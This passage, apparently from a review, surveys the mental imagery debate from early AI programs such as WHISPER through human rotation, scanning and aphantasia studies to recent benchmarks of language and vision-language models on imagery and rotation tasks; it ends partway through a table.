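The program could form images of a chair and a car, according to Davies's (2006) summary of the paper. To add a wheel to the car, it began with a rough outline of the car on the surface. A procedure named PUT called another, FIND, to locate the wheel well, then scaled the wheel to fit and drew it there. A third procedure, SCAN, shifted the image to centre the part of interest. The image faded towards the edges, where FIND might miss things.

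Kosslyn and Shwartz thought that people would mostly use imagery to retrieve facts they had never stored explicitly. In *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images*, Kosslyn gives the example of deciding whether a horse's knees are higher than the tip of its tail. Few people have memorised the answer, but many say they picture a horse and look. A program could do the same with an image of a horse, although it could also store the heights of the knees and the tip of the tail as numbers and compare them.

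The surface image is an array in the computer's memory. Kosslyn considers this array spatial because of how a program retrieves its cells, as with the stored list for the cup and the plate.

Kosslyn and Shwartz based the simulation's structure on experiments with human imagery, and they made the image fade at the edges because mental images seem to have limits. So if the program has trouble with very large images, as people do, that is not independent evidence that people use an array. The program does show that the theory is definite enough to run, which mattered when critics doubted whether talk of mental pictures meant anything precise.

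Later designs kept the division between stored descriptions and temporary images. In *Computational Imagery*, Glasgow and Papadias (1992) proposed a descriptive long-term memory with two working representations, one for what things look like and one for where they are. The location representation is an array whose cells contain the names of objects, so it combines a pictorial layout with symbolic contents in a single structure.

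### WHISPER and the falling blocks

The most detailed demonstration from this period is WHISPER, a program that predicts how a pile of blocks will collapse. Funt (1980), in *Problem-Solving with Diagrammatic Representations*, describes its three main components. The first is a diagram, a side view of the pile in a square array, with a different character for each block. The second is a symbolic reasoner that encodes some basic physics, such as when a block is unstable. Between them is a simulated retina, a set of small processors in 36 wedges around a centre. Each processor covers one region of the diagram, and the regions are smaller near the centre, so WHISPER has to point the retina at whatever it has to examine closely.

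The program repeats these steps:

1. The reasoner uses the retina to find each block's centre of area and its points of contact with other blocks, and works out which blocks are unstable.
2. It picks the most important instability and points the retina at the corner around which that block will turn.
3. The retina simulates the turn. Every processor that the block covers passes its mark to the next processor around the ring, and a collision occurs when a mark arrives at a processor that another block already covers.
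4. The program redraws the block in the diagram, stopping slightly short of the predicted collision. It then points the retina at the gap and turns the block further until the gap closes.
5. It outputs the new diagram and starts again from step 1.

The retina has 36 wedges, so a full simulated turn takes 36 steps of 10 degrees each, whatever the shape of the block. The coarse resolution makes blocks look slightly bigger than they are, so the simulation may predict a collision that doesn't happen, but it never misses a real one.

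In Funt's main example, block B rests on a pillar and overhangs it. B topples over the pillar's corner and hits block D, which is balanced on a small triangular block. D tips over and hits the table. B then loses its support, falls further and hits D again. WHISPER stops there because the problem has become too complex for it. Nobody had to tell the program that B and D might collide. A program using equations of motion would need separate tests to detect when a moving object hits something, and these are difficult to write for objects of arbitrary shape.

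The diagram also helps with the frame problem, which is working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. When WHISPER redraws B, the contacts and empty spaces around B change with it and everything else stays the same. A map has the same advantage over a list of statements. Funt acknowledges, though, that a more ambitious version would face the frame problem again because the diagram can't show velocities.

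WHISPER's reasoner is still symbolic. It determines where to look, which block moves, and even which direction is up. Sloman describes this kind of arrangement as using one form of representation to control another. Funt says that WHISPER's success supports experimenting on diagrams but is not an argument against deduction.

The diagram may not have needed to be an array. Funt notes that any format would do, even a list of equations for line segments, as long as each processor in the retina receives the correct input. Spatial processing happens in the retina, where neighbouring processors cover neighbouring regions. The retina's speed depends on all the processors working at once, which Funt could only simulate on the computers he had.

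### A neural network that rotates objects

The programs described so far use formats that people designed by hand. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hybrid built from neural networks. The model decides whether two views show the same object or mirror images, a task first used by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler in 1971. Each object is a chain of ten cubes with three bends.

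The model has three networks, each trained separately:

- A spatial encoder turns a single view into a three-dimensional grid of activations. In training, it receives two views of an object, and the model rotates the grid from each view to reconstruct the other. This makes the grid equivariant under rotation.
- A describer turns the grid into a sequence of nine directions, such as "up, up, left", that leads from the cube nearest the viewer to the far end of the chain.
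- A decision network compares the descriptions of the two objects. It answers "same" or "mirror", or it chooses a turn of 90 degrees either way or 180 degrees. The model applies the turn to one of the grids, describes the object again and repeats the comparison.

The design came partly from a virtual-reality experiment with 19 people, four of whom the researchers excluded for atypical behaviour. The objects differed in orientation by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees around a vertical axis. In one condition, people could turn an object with a thumbstick, but the object disappeared while it was turning. They made only 1.05 turns per trial on average, and usually stopped once the objects were within 45 degrees of each other. Khazoum and colleagues inferred that people compare rough descriptions that stay the same within a quarter-turn, and built the describer to work this way.

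The model was correct on 96.1% of trials with objects it had not seen in training. People scored 91.1% without the thumbstick and 95.3% with it. The model made no turns when the objects were aligned, 0.71 on average at 60 degrees, and 1.03 at both 120 and 180 degrees. If each turn takes a fixed time, response times should rise roughly in a straight line up to 120 degrees, as they do in people. The model doesn't predict the further rise to 180 degrees that people show without the thumbstick.

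The model matches people less closely in the details. For a given angle, people's response times did not depend significantly on how many turns they made, and the model's errors did not fall on the same trials as theirs. The number of turns matches partly because the researchers gave the model quarter-turns and half-turns after seeing how people behaved.

Khazoum and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the model:

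| Version | Result on new objects |
|---|---|
| Full model | 96.1% |
| No turns, only "same" or "mirror" | 97.0% |
| Describer without the part that writes the directions | 90.7% |
| A single untrained layer in place of the describer | 38.5% |
| Ordinary image networks trained directly on the task | about 50%, which is chance |
| Describer working from the image, without the spatial encoder | could not describe the objects reliably |

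(A score can be below chance because a trial counts as a failure if the model hasn't answered after six turns.)

The last row doesn't establish that the model needs the spatial grid, because removing the encoder also removes everything it learned from reconstructing one view from another. The 90.7% doesn't establish how well the model would do without symbols either, because the remaining part of the describer had already learned to support the written directions.

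The version that makes no turns is the strongest evidence against the view that the task requires mental rotation, because it shows that a large enough decision network can compare the two descriptions directly. Turning does help a smaller network. With one layer instead of three, the decision network scored 96.1% when it could choose turns and 86.2% when it could not.

The researchers used both formats because, in their view, earlier experiments suggested that people rotate something spatial, while the small number of turns and the imprecise alignment suggested that people decide using something more abstract. They concede that the model could have rotated the descriptions instead, and that they don't know whether it fully needs the three-dimensional grid. To rotate a description a quarter-turn clockwise, as seen from above, a program could change every "away from the viewer" to "right",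 every "right" to "towards the viewer", and so on, leaving "up" and "down" unchanged. It would then only have to check which end of the chain was now nearest.

### From hand-built formats to trained networks

WHISPER, the imagery simulation and the rotation model all use a picture-like structure to represent one particular arrangement and symbols to decide what to do with it. The spatial structure is easy to update, and a symbolic rule such as "an unsupported block falls" applies to many arrangements. These are reasons to build a hybrid whether or not people or trained networks work that way.

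The main objection to using these programs as evidence about current AI is that their designers chose the formats. A vision-language model, by contrast, is trained to produce correct outputs, and any internal format that produces them may be enough. Even in the rotation model, the researchers specified how the grid rotates and which nine-direction description was correct, so the networks only learned to fill in two formats they were given. The ordinary image networks were less constrained, but they failed on new objects, so examining them wouldn't show which format a successful network would develop.

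## Experiments on human mental imagery and the tests they supplied

Psychologists have tried to infer the format of human mental representations from experiments on what people can do and how long they take to do it. AI researchers now run versions of these experiments on trained models.

### Rotating objects, scanning maps and combining letters

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults pairs of line drawings of objects made of cubes, like those the rotation model compared. Half the pairs showed the same object at two orientations, and half showed an object and its mirror image. Each person judged 1,600 pairs, pulling one lever for "same" and another for "different". Shepard and Metzler used mirror images to stop people from answering by spotting a feature that only one of the objects had.

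The orientations in the "same" pairs differed by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. Correct answers took about 1 second at 0 degrees and between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. For every participant, the time rose in a straight line with the angle, and each additional second corresponded to roughly 60 degrees on average. Only 3.2% of answers were wrong. All eight people said that they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

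In half of the "same" pairs, one drawing was a rotated copy of the other. In the rest, the object had rotated in depth around a vertical axis, which changes the shape of the drawing. People were no slower with rotations in depth, so they were probably not rotating a copy of the flat drawing. A two-dimensional array like WHISPER's diagram could handle only rotations in the plane of the page.

In the best-known study of image scanning, Kosslyn and his collaborators (1978) had people memorise a map of a fictitious island with seven marked places (described in *Visual mental imagery*, a 2024 review by Spagna, Heidenry and colleagues). People then pictured the map, focused on one place, heard the name of another, and pressed a button when they could "see" it. The seven places made 21 pairs, and people took longer when the two places were farther apart on the map. You would expect this if people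 move their attention across something laid out like the map. If they had stored the distances as statements, there would be no obvious reason for "12 centimetres" to take longer to look up than "3 centimetres".

In a third line of research, psychologists tested whether people can discover something in a mental image that they did not put there. In 1985 Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg showed people ambiguous figures, such as a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and asked them to find the other interpretation in a mental image. Nobody could, but they found it after drawing the figure from memory and looking at the drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image contains only the interpretation the person has already given it.

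*Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989) challenged this conclusion with patterns that people had never seen. The experimenter described each pattern aloud while the participants kept their eyes closed. For one pattern, they had to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and place a capital J at the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella.

Twelve students each heard six such descriptions, all with three steps. They guessed what the pattern would be after every step, in case the answer could be worked out from the names of the parts. There were no correct guesses after the first step and only three in 72 after the second, all for the same pattern. The students also drew what they had imagined. Their drawings showed that they had carried out the steps correctly in 48 of the 72 trials, which had these results:

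| Pattern | How to make it | Correctly assembled | Named from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | D on its side, with J below | 11 | 10 |
| Musical note | F and b joined, with the loop of the b flipped | 9 | 8 |
| Hourglass | N with an added diagonal, on its side | 10 | 4 |
| Pine tree | H on its side, with a triangle on top | 8 | 1 |
| Yield sign | T upside down, with a triangle on top | 6 | 0 |
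| Clock face | k in a circle, without its lower half | 4 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 48%, but it varied widely between patterns. The umbrella and the musical note were easy, while hardly anyone recognised the last three. Some of the failures may be due to strict scoring, which counted only names chosen in advance. An earlier experiment in the same paper accepted any name that fitted. Students in that experiment named the pattern in 30 of the 43 trials in which they had transformed it correctly, and in none of the 14 in which the transformation had gone badly wrong. This suggests that they were using the pattern's geometry and not just guessing from the description.

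### Tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn set out his objections to picture theories of imagery at length in *Mental Imagery: In Search of a Theory* (2002). His central objection is that many imagery experiments measure what people know about seeing. People asked to imagine something try to re-create what it would be like to see it, including how long it would take. He calls this knowledge tacit because people can use it without being able to state it.

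He compares the mind to a sealed box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain longer sequence. An engineer could study the wiring for years without finding the reason. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". The regularity comes from what the pulses represent. Similarly, scanning times might rise with distance because people know that looking across a longer distance takes longer.

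Pylyshyn's test for tacit knowledge is to change people's beliefs or instructions. If the results change to match, they probably don't come from a fixed property of the imagery system. He and Liam Bannon showed people a map with a light at each place, where switching on one light switched off the previous one. They asked people to imagine the map and press a button when they could see the next light come on. The time between presses did not depend on the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place and then gave its compass direction from a second place. They had to consult the image, but nothing in the task suggested travelling across it. Distance again made no difference.

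Defenders of picture theories have replied that people don't know enough to fake the results. When Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan described imagery experiments to people and asked what would happen, they often got the scanning result wrong. Pylyshyn answers that this tests people's theories of psychology, whereas his explanation requires only that they know what looking at a map is like. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker had people judge whether an arrow pointed at a dot they remembered. People correctly predicted that responses would be slower for farther dots, but not that they would also be slow for the nearest ones. Pylyshyn attributes the slow responses at short distances to a separate effect, perhaps crowding of attention.

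The experiments with lights and compass directions are good evidence that scanning times don't directly measure distances in an image, but weaker evidence that the image has no layout. Someone looking at a paper map can also jump from one place to another, even though the map has a layout.

Pylyshyn concedes that tacit knowledge probably doesn't explain mental rotation, because changing what people believe does not seem to affect it, but he argues that the result reveals little about format. Eye-movement recordings show that people look back and forth between the two objects and compare their features, and the effect of angle disappears when simpler figures have a distinctive landmark. In his own experiments, the apparent speed of rotation depended on the complexity of the figure and of the comparison that followed. None of these findings would be expected if people rotated a whole rigid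 picture. Limited working memory might also force a system to update a description a few degrees at a time, as in Anderson's propositional model.

He finds the umbrella example equally unconvincing, because anyone who knows that an umbrella has a curved top above a vertical stick can infer the answer from the parts. He cites a harder test by Slezak. *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?* asked people to memorise unfamiliar shapes and mentally turn them 90 degrees clockwise. The turned shapes looked like something obvious, but nobody recognised them in imagery. The same people could draw the shapes from memory, turn the paper and see the answer at once.

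Finke and colleagues could reply that inference from the parts requires their geometry, which they claimed images contain in a usable form. This claim is compatible with Pylyshyn's view if a description can also contain the geometry, for instance by listing the positions and angles of the curves and lines. The letter task therefore rules out the idea that an image is only a label such as "D and J", but leaves open whether it is a picture or a detailed description.

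### Whether the space has to be real

Kosslyn had defended the array in his simulation as spatial because of how a program retrieves its cells. Pylyshyn objects that nothing about an array forces a program to visit the cells between two others when it moves from one to the other. The programmer has to add that rule, and could add the same rule to a list of sentences by requiring the program to go through every name between two places on the list. An array therefore doesn't explain why scanning takes longer over longer distances. A physical surface would, because anything moving from one point to another on it has to cross the space between them. So Pylyshyn argues that a spatial format explains the data only if we take it literally, as a claim about how images are laid out in the brain.

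Kosslyn and two colleagues accepted the challenge in a commentary published with Pylyshyn's article. They granted that behaviour alone couldn't settle the matter, citing Anderson's argument that one format can mimic another, but thought evidence from the brain could. The primary visual cortex, also called Area 17, is the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. It is laid out roughly like the retina, so damage to neighbouring spots causes blind spots in neighbouring parts of the visual field. Its connections to later areas preserve this layout. Rules about which places are neighbours are therefore built into the wiring, so the theorist doesn't have to add them.

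This establishes a map-like format for vision, but mental images might not use it. In 1995, Kosslyn reported that imagining large and small objects activated different parts of the visual cortex, matching the parts that respond when people see objects of those sizes. Pylyshyn pointed out that the activity had moved but did not cover a larger area, as an explanation based on distances across the cortex would require it to. Kosslyn's side answered that the explanation depends on how much of the visual field each patch of cortex represents to the areas that receive its signals, not on how large the patch looks to an observer.

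They also had newer evidence. In one study, people imagined a bow-tie pattern either upright or on its side. The activity in Area 17 fell along the line that represents the vertical or the horizontal middle of the visual field, almost exactly as when people saw the pattern. In another, magnetic pulses that disrupted the visual cortex impaired imagery as much as perception. Because the pulses directly changed the activity, this result makes it harder to dismiss that activity as a side effect. Of the 21 imagery studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) that they knew of, 15 found activity in Area 17 or the neighbouring Area 18.

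In *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) presented such evidence as "ending the imagery debate" and concluded that people do not always rely on propositional representations and can also use depictive ones. Another 2015 review, by Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues, describes visual imagery as a weak form of perception and reports that brain activity during imagery resembles activity during seeing. Researchers can sometimes tell which striped pattern or object a person is imagining from activity patterns in the early visual cortex, even when overall activity there does not increase.

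The modest conclusion that people can use a depictive format has better support than the view that imagery requires the early visual cortex. Pylyshyn cited people blinded by damage to the visual cortex who could still form images, and blind people who showed the usual rotation and scanning effects. He also noted that Area 17 is a flat map, whereas Shepard and Metzler's participants rotated objects in depth as fast as in the picture plane. Spagna and colleagues later reviewed studies of images of faces, colours, shapes, letters and spatial arrangements. They found consistent activity in frontal and parietal networks and part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, but not in the early visual cortex. Patients typically lose imagery after damage to the left temporal lobe rather than the early visual cortex.

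### People who report no mental images

Some people have never been able to form a visual image voluntarily, a condition called aphantasia. They can describe what a horse looks like but say they see nothing when they try to picture one. They do about as well as everyone else on many imagery tasks, though they should do badly if people solved these tasks by inspecting pictures in the mind. *Revisiting the Mental Imagery Debate*, an opinion letter, proposes reopening the debate because of brain-imaging studies of people with aphantasia.

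In an fMRI study by Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, 39 people, some with visual imagery and some without it (aphantasia), saw two pictures one after the other. A number then told them which one to visualise, and they judged whether a test picture matched it exactly. The people with aphantasia did not differ significantly from the others in accuracy or speed. With so few participants, a small difference could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

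One explanation is that people with aphantasia use words. They might remember a picture as "a cat facing left with its tail up" and check the test picture against that description. This works less well for meaningless shapes, which are hard to describe exactly. Tian and colleagues found that both groups were slower with such shapes than with familiar objects, but the slowdown was not significantly larger for people with aphantasia. Verbal descriptions therefore seem unlikely to be the whole explanation.

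People with aphantasia may also form images without being aware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a psychological definition of imagery as perceptual representation that sensory input doesn't directly trigger. This definition doesn't require awareness. Earlier studies that Tian and colleagues summarise offer mixed support. When people with aphantasia listened to sounds such as a dog barking or traffic, researchers could identify the sound from activity in the early visual cortex, but they couldn't when the same people tried to imagine the sounds. This might mean that visual information reaches the area automatically but not on demand. Spagna and colleagues report that people with aphantasia have weaker functional connections between the frontal and parietal networks and the visual areas of the temporal lobe, which would fit this explanation.

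A third possibility is that people with aphantasia lack only one kind of imagery. Object imagery represents what things look like, including their colours and textures, while spatial imagery represents where things are and how they move. You can know where the furniture is in a dark room without picturing what it looks like. Mental rotation and map scanning depend mostly on spatial information, so someone with only spatial imagery could do both. This would also explain why blind people show the usual effects. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* describes a spatial image, in Kosslyn's theory, as a configuration of points in space. If that is right, people with aphantasia may still use a format that preserves layout, even though they see no pictures.

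Tian and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained a program on brain activity recorded while people looked at the meaningless shapes, then tested it on activity recorded while people held a shape in mind. Using activity from part of the left parietal lobe, an area often involved in spatial tasks, the program did better than chance, and about equally well for both groups. The result met only the looser of their two statistical thresholds.

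Researchers compared brain activity for familiar objects with representations in CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned images, with separate encoders for images and text. In part of the left hemisphere's visual cortex, objects that the image encoder represented similarly produced similar activity, and this match was linked to experiencing imagery. Other areas matched the text encoder whether or not people experienced images. The brain may therefore store both visual and language-based knowledge of the same object. But this doesn't show that any area uses a pictorial format, because the comparison measures only which objects are represented similarly, and a list of visual features could give the same similarities as a picture.

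Reports of imagery are also hard to compare between people. Schwarzkopf (2024) distinguishes projectors, whose images seem to overlay what they see, from associators, who do not "see" an image but can still have a clear visual representation of something such as a face. An associator might tell a researcher that they have no images. Some people in aphantasia studies may therefore have images but experience them differently from others.

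### What a machine's success would show

A machine that correctly distinguishes rotated objects from mirror images can compare their shapes, but it might do so by matching landmarks or comparing descriptions, without rotating anything, as one version of the rotation model did. Shepard and Metzler's evidence for rotation was that response time increased with the angle, and many AI models have no equivalent measure. A language model does a similar amount of computation for each token whether the angle is 20 degrees or 160. Researchers could count the tokens it writes before answering, but a longer explanation for a larger angle may just imitate how people explain such problems. Lower accuracy at larger angles would also be ambiguous, because some orientations might be rarer in the training data.

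The scanning experiment is even less informative for a model trained on human writing. The training text includes countless accounts of journeys and may include descriptions of the experiment itself, so the model could report longer times for longer distances without having anything like a map. Pylyshyn's objection is therefore stronger for machines than for people, but his remedy of changing the instructions is also easier to apply to them. If the times stopped depending on distance when the prompt described lights switching on and off, they would probably come from knowledge about scanning. If they still depended on distance, this would not prove that the model had a map, because a habit learned in training can also persist when the instructions change. If the model gave the correct compass direction from one place to another, this would show that it has their positions, but it could store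 them as coordinates rather than as a picture.

The letter task, which researchers have since given to language models, tests a more substantial ability. The original patterns have been in print since 1989, so a model might remember that D and J make an umbrella. Success with new patterns, described only in words, would show that the model can work out how the parts fit together and recognise the result. It would not show that the model uses a pictorial format, because a list of lines and curves with their positions could be enough. Failure would not rule out a pictorial format either, since people assembled the yield sign correctly and still failed to name it. A fair comparison therefore needs human scores for each pattern. It also needs the students' drawings or an equivalent, such as the model's report of where the lines are after each step, to separate mistakes in assembling a pattern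 from failures to recognise it.

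## How current models behave on imagery and rotation tasks

The best language models now score higher than people on new versions of the letter task. But many models that take in images do badly at comparing rotated letters or working out what someone facing another way can see. We can't directly infer from either result what format a model uses.

### The letter task with new patterns

For *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) wrote 48 new sets of instructions and reworded 12 from the 1989 experiments for clarity. In one of the new sets, you imagine two lowercase o's side by side, press them together until they touch, then put a third o on top, in the centre, and a lowercase v underneath. The result could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream.

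A hundred American adults each listened to 15 of the 60 sets, without drawing anything, and said what the final figure looked like. The models received all 60 as text. Many answers were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so McCarty and Morales made a picture of each final figure and asked 376 other people how well it represented each answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). They also graded every answer themselves and averaged the two grades.

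| Participant | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview, November 2025) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025), high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro (June 2025) | 3.31 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (takes images and text) | 1.99 |
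| Qwen 3 (text only) | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales list o3 among the models that significantly outperformed people, but its result misses their own threshold for significance. They made 18 comparisons with the human average, which would probably produce at least one false positive at the usual threshold of .05, so they lowered the threshold to .05/18, or .0028. The p-value for o3 was .0067. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro all meet the lower threshold.

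The human responses also included 54 "I don't know" answers, while the model responses included none. This can't explain the gap, because even if each of those answers counted as a 1, leaving them out would raise the human average only to about 2.92.

Memory of the original patterns is not a good explanation either, because the 48 new sets were not in print and no model solved all of the old ones. But the models probably benefited from general knowledge of what letters look like, since people often describe letters in writing and use characters to draw faces and other small pictures.

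### Whether the models reasoned in words

Psychologists have often assumed that people can solve the letter task only with mental pictures. McCarty and Morales argue that a pictorial format is probably unnecessary, because language models manipulate words and the best of them outperform people on it. They acknowledge that some models may have gained visual knowledge in a language-like form from training on images. But they think the models probably don't form pictures internally, since image generators often fail to combine parts correctly.

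The task itself does not require a pictorial format. If each o in the ice-cream pattern has a radius of 1, the first two can be centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the third, which rests on both, at about (0, 1.7). The v runs from (−1, −1) down to (0, −3) and back up to (1, −1). A program could work out from these numbers that the three circles form a triangle above a downward-pointing wedge. If it also had a sentence describing an ice cream as round scoops on a pointed cone, it could name the figure without storing a picture.

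It is unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 did anything like this. Their developers have not disclosed how they built or trained them, and both models accept images as well as text. McCarty and Morales infer from the low cost of running the models that they did not generate hidden images. That inference is reasonable, but a model could still keep a map-like arrangement in its activations without generating an image.

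Giving a model only text doesn't determine the format of its internal states either. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave written problems to models trained on both text and images. They found the direction in each model's activations that best separated text from images, and removed it while the model worked. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following written directions around a grid fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6. Similar interventions also reduced performance on written mental-rotation problems. The models were therefore using something that image training had introduced or strengthened, though Zhang and colleagues note that this need not be an image-like scene.

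The effect of reasoning effort is equally hard to interpret. Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer, and the effort setting controls how much. GPT-5 scored 3.35 at high effort, 2.97 at medium, 2.53 at low and 2.04 at minimal. McCarty and Morales take this as a sign that the model uses language to solve the task. They may be right, since a model can write down where each stroke is and refer back to it. But every extra token gives the network another round of computation, which would also help a model that was updating an internal map.

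They also thought that if the pictorial account were right, making models draw each step might help. When o3 had to use OpenAI's image generator, its score fell significantly, from 3.13 to 2.77. Two weaker models scored about the same with images as without. This is weak evidence against pictures inside the model, because a person might also do worse working from someone else's clumsy drawings than with their eyes closed. With images, o3 scored 2.77 at both medium and high effort, which suggests that mistakes in the drawings may have limited its score.

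The grading adds some uncertainty. McCarty and Morales added their own grades because the outside graders kept giving high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. As a result, half of every score came from two people who knew what each figure was meant to be. They graded each distinct answer rather than each participant, so they had little chance to favour a model directly. They may still have preferred the intended name to an unusual but good one, which would help whoever gave the intended name more often. The published data list the outside grades separately, so anyone can repeat the comparison using only those.

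McCarty and Morales also asked the human participants how vivid their mental images were. Vividness did not predict success, and the one person who reported no imagery had the fifth-highest score of the 100. These results fit the aphantasia research, though the second comes from a single person, and a questionnaire about vividness can't show what format people's mental representations take.

Finally, they use the distinction between object imagery and spatial imagery to suggest an alternative, that the models may represent where the strokes are without representing what the figure would look like. This seems more plausible than the claim that the models only manipulate words, because the task depends almost entirely on where things are. But it doesn't settle which format the models use, since a model could store the positions in a grid or as coordinates.

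### Puzzles with part of the picture missing

Models do much worse on some tasks that start from an image. Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperphantasia*, made 1,200 puzzles that require the solver to complete a picture. There are 300 of each of these kinds, divided equally between easy, medium and hard:

- **Seven Segments:** The image has numbered dots, and the text says which ones to join. The lines form digits like those on a calculator.
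- **Connect the Dots:** Dots mark the outline of an object, and the solver chooses its name from four options.
- **Linear Trajectory:** Part of one side of a triangle is missing, and the solver chooses which of four points it leads to.
- **Parabolic Trajectory:** The image shows the first part of a ball's path, and the solver chooses where the ball will land.

The table compares people with the newest model in the study, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

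| Puzzle | People, easy | Gemini, easy | People, hard | Gemini, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Segments | 100% (assumed) | 98% | 100% (assumed) | 96% |
| Connect the Dots | 99% | 99% | 95% | 68% |
| Linear Trajectory | 100% | 42% | 89% | 43% |
| Parabolic Trajectory | 100% | 30% | 52% | 24% |

At least three people answered each question except in Seven Segments, where the researchers tried a few puzzles themselves and assumed a human score of 100%. Guessing would score 25% on the other three kinds of question, so Gemini was close to chance on those about the ball's path.

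The puzzles don't show that Gemini can imagine digits but not trajectories. As Sepehri and colleagues point out, a model can solve Seven Segments by learning which sets of edges make which digits. Failure is also ambiguous, because a model may have trouble reading the image rather than imagining the digits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 1% of the easy Seven Segments puzzles, and none when the researchers drew the lines in so that nothing was left to imagine. With the lines drawn in, GPT-4o went from 3% to 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 51% to 98%. Claude therefore had trouble reading the image, while the other two could read the finished digits but often failed to construct them.

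The triangle puzzles don't require imagery either. If the visible part of a side runs from (0, 0) to (40, 20), simple arithmetic shows that its extension passes through (100, 50). A purely symbolic program with accurate coordinates would find the correct point every time. A model that fails may be unable to get accurate positions from the image, or it may have them and not use them. Giving it a pictorial format would not obviously fix either problem.

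Training can also raise the scores without changing the model's design. Sepehri and colleagues trained a small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL 2.5, by rewarding correct answers. After training on 2,000 easy triangle puzzles, it solved 95% of the easy ones, up from 27%, but its score on the medium ones fell from 18% to 9%. It had learned to choose the point closest to the visible line, which stops working when more of the line is missing. Training on a mixture of easy and medium ball puzzles worked better, raising the model's score on the hard ones from 18% to 44%, not far below the human score of 52%. So a low score before training doesn't show that a model lacks a format the task requires.

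### Rotated letters

Imagery researchers have relied more on rotation tasks, because people take longer to answer when the angle is larger. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) showed people and models pairs of letters and asked whether the two were the same or mirror images. The full set had 3,744 pairs, covering all 26 letters at 36 angles. Each person judged 50 pairs from a fifth of the set, and at least ten people judged each pair.

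People were correct on 79.6% of the pairs, where chance is 50%. Four vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 56.7%. Asking them to reason step by step made almost no difference. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) averaged 58.1%.

Models were less accurate at the angles where people were slower, with a correlation of −0.88. Budny and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models lack the step-by-step visual processing that people use. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it covers only angles up to 90 degrees, in steps of 10, and people's times rise steadily over that range. Any model whose accuracy falls steadily over the same range will produce a strong negative correlation, even if accuracy falls only because the model was trained on more upright letters than tilted ones.

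Budny and colleagues found better evidence in a counting task. People counted overlapping shapes correctly 71.8% of the time when the shapes were different colours and 69.9% when they were all one colour. The reasoning models scored 72.1% and 43.9%. A model can count differently coloured shapes by writing "the red one, the blue one", but it has no easy way to name several overlapping shapes of the same colour. Colour might also help the vision encoder tell the shapes apart, but the result still suggests that these models depend on words to keep track of objects, while people can move their attention from one to the next.

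In a further test, o3 could use software to crop and rotate the images. On 100 difficult rotation trials, it was correct 88.8% of the time, compared with 75.2% for people and 48.4% for reasoning models without the tools. The software works on an array of pixels, which is a pictorial representation, so a pictorial operation outside the model made the task much easier. That supports the second sense of "need", although a program could also have rotated a list of the letter's strokes. The tools didn't help o3 count overlapping shapes of one colour. With eight shapes, it was correct in 10% of trials, compared with 73.5% for people.

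*Decoupling the Components of Geometric Understanding in Vision Language Models* (Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 American adults and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, on finding the odd one out among six shapes. In some sets, all six shapes had the same orientation, so the task required no mental rotation. In others, each shape had its own orientation. Orientation made no significant difference to the adults' accuracy. Gemini was nearly as accurate as the adults when every shape was at 90 degrees, less accurate at the other shared orientations, and least accurate when the orientations were mixed.

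Gemini also did worse when all six shapes had the same orientation and only that shared orientation changed. An inability to rotate shapes can't explain this result, though it might explain the poor result with mixed orientations. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that geometry textbooks, from which models may have learned, usually show figures in standard positions. Familiarity with standard positions could therefore account for much of what looks like trouble with rotation, including in the letter task.

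### Seeing from someone else's position

If you stand opposite someone, your left is their right, and a 6 on the floor between you looks like a 9 to them. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could work this out at every angle. They showed four OpenAI models a room from above, with a person and one or two symbols on the floor. The models had to say which symbol the person saw, or whether it was on the person's left or right. In a harder version, they had to say which symbol the person saw on a given side. The full test had 27,000 trials.

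These are some of the accuracies, grouped by the angle between the viewer's direction and the person's:

| Model and question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, which symbol | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, which symbol | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini, which symbol | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
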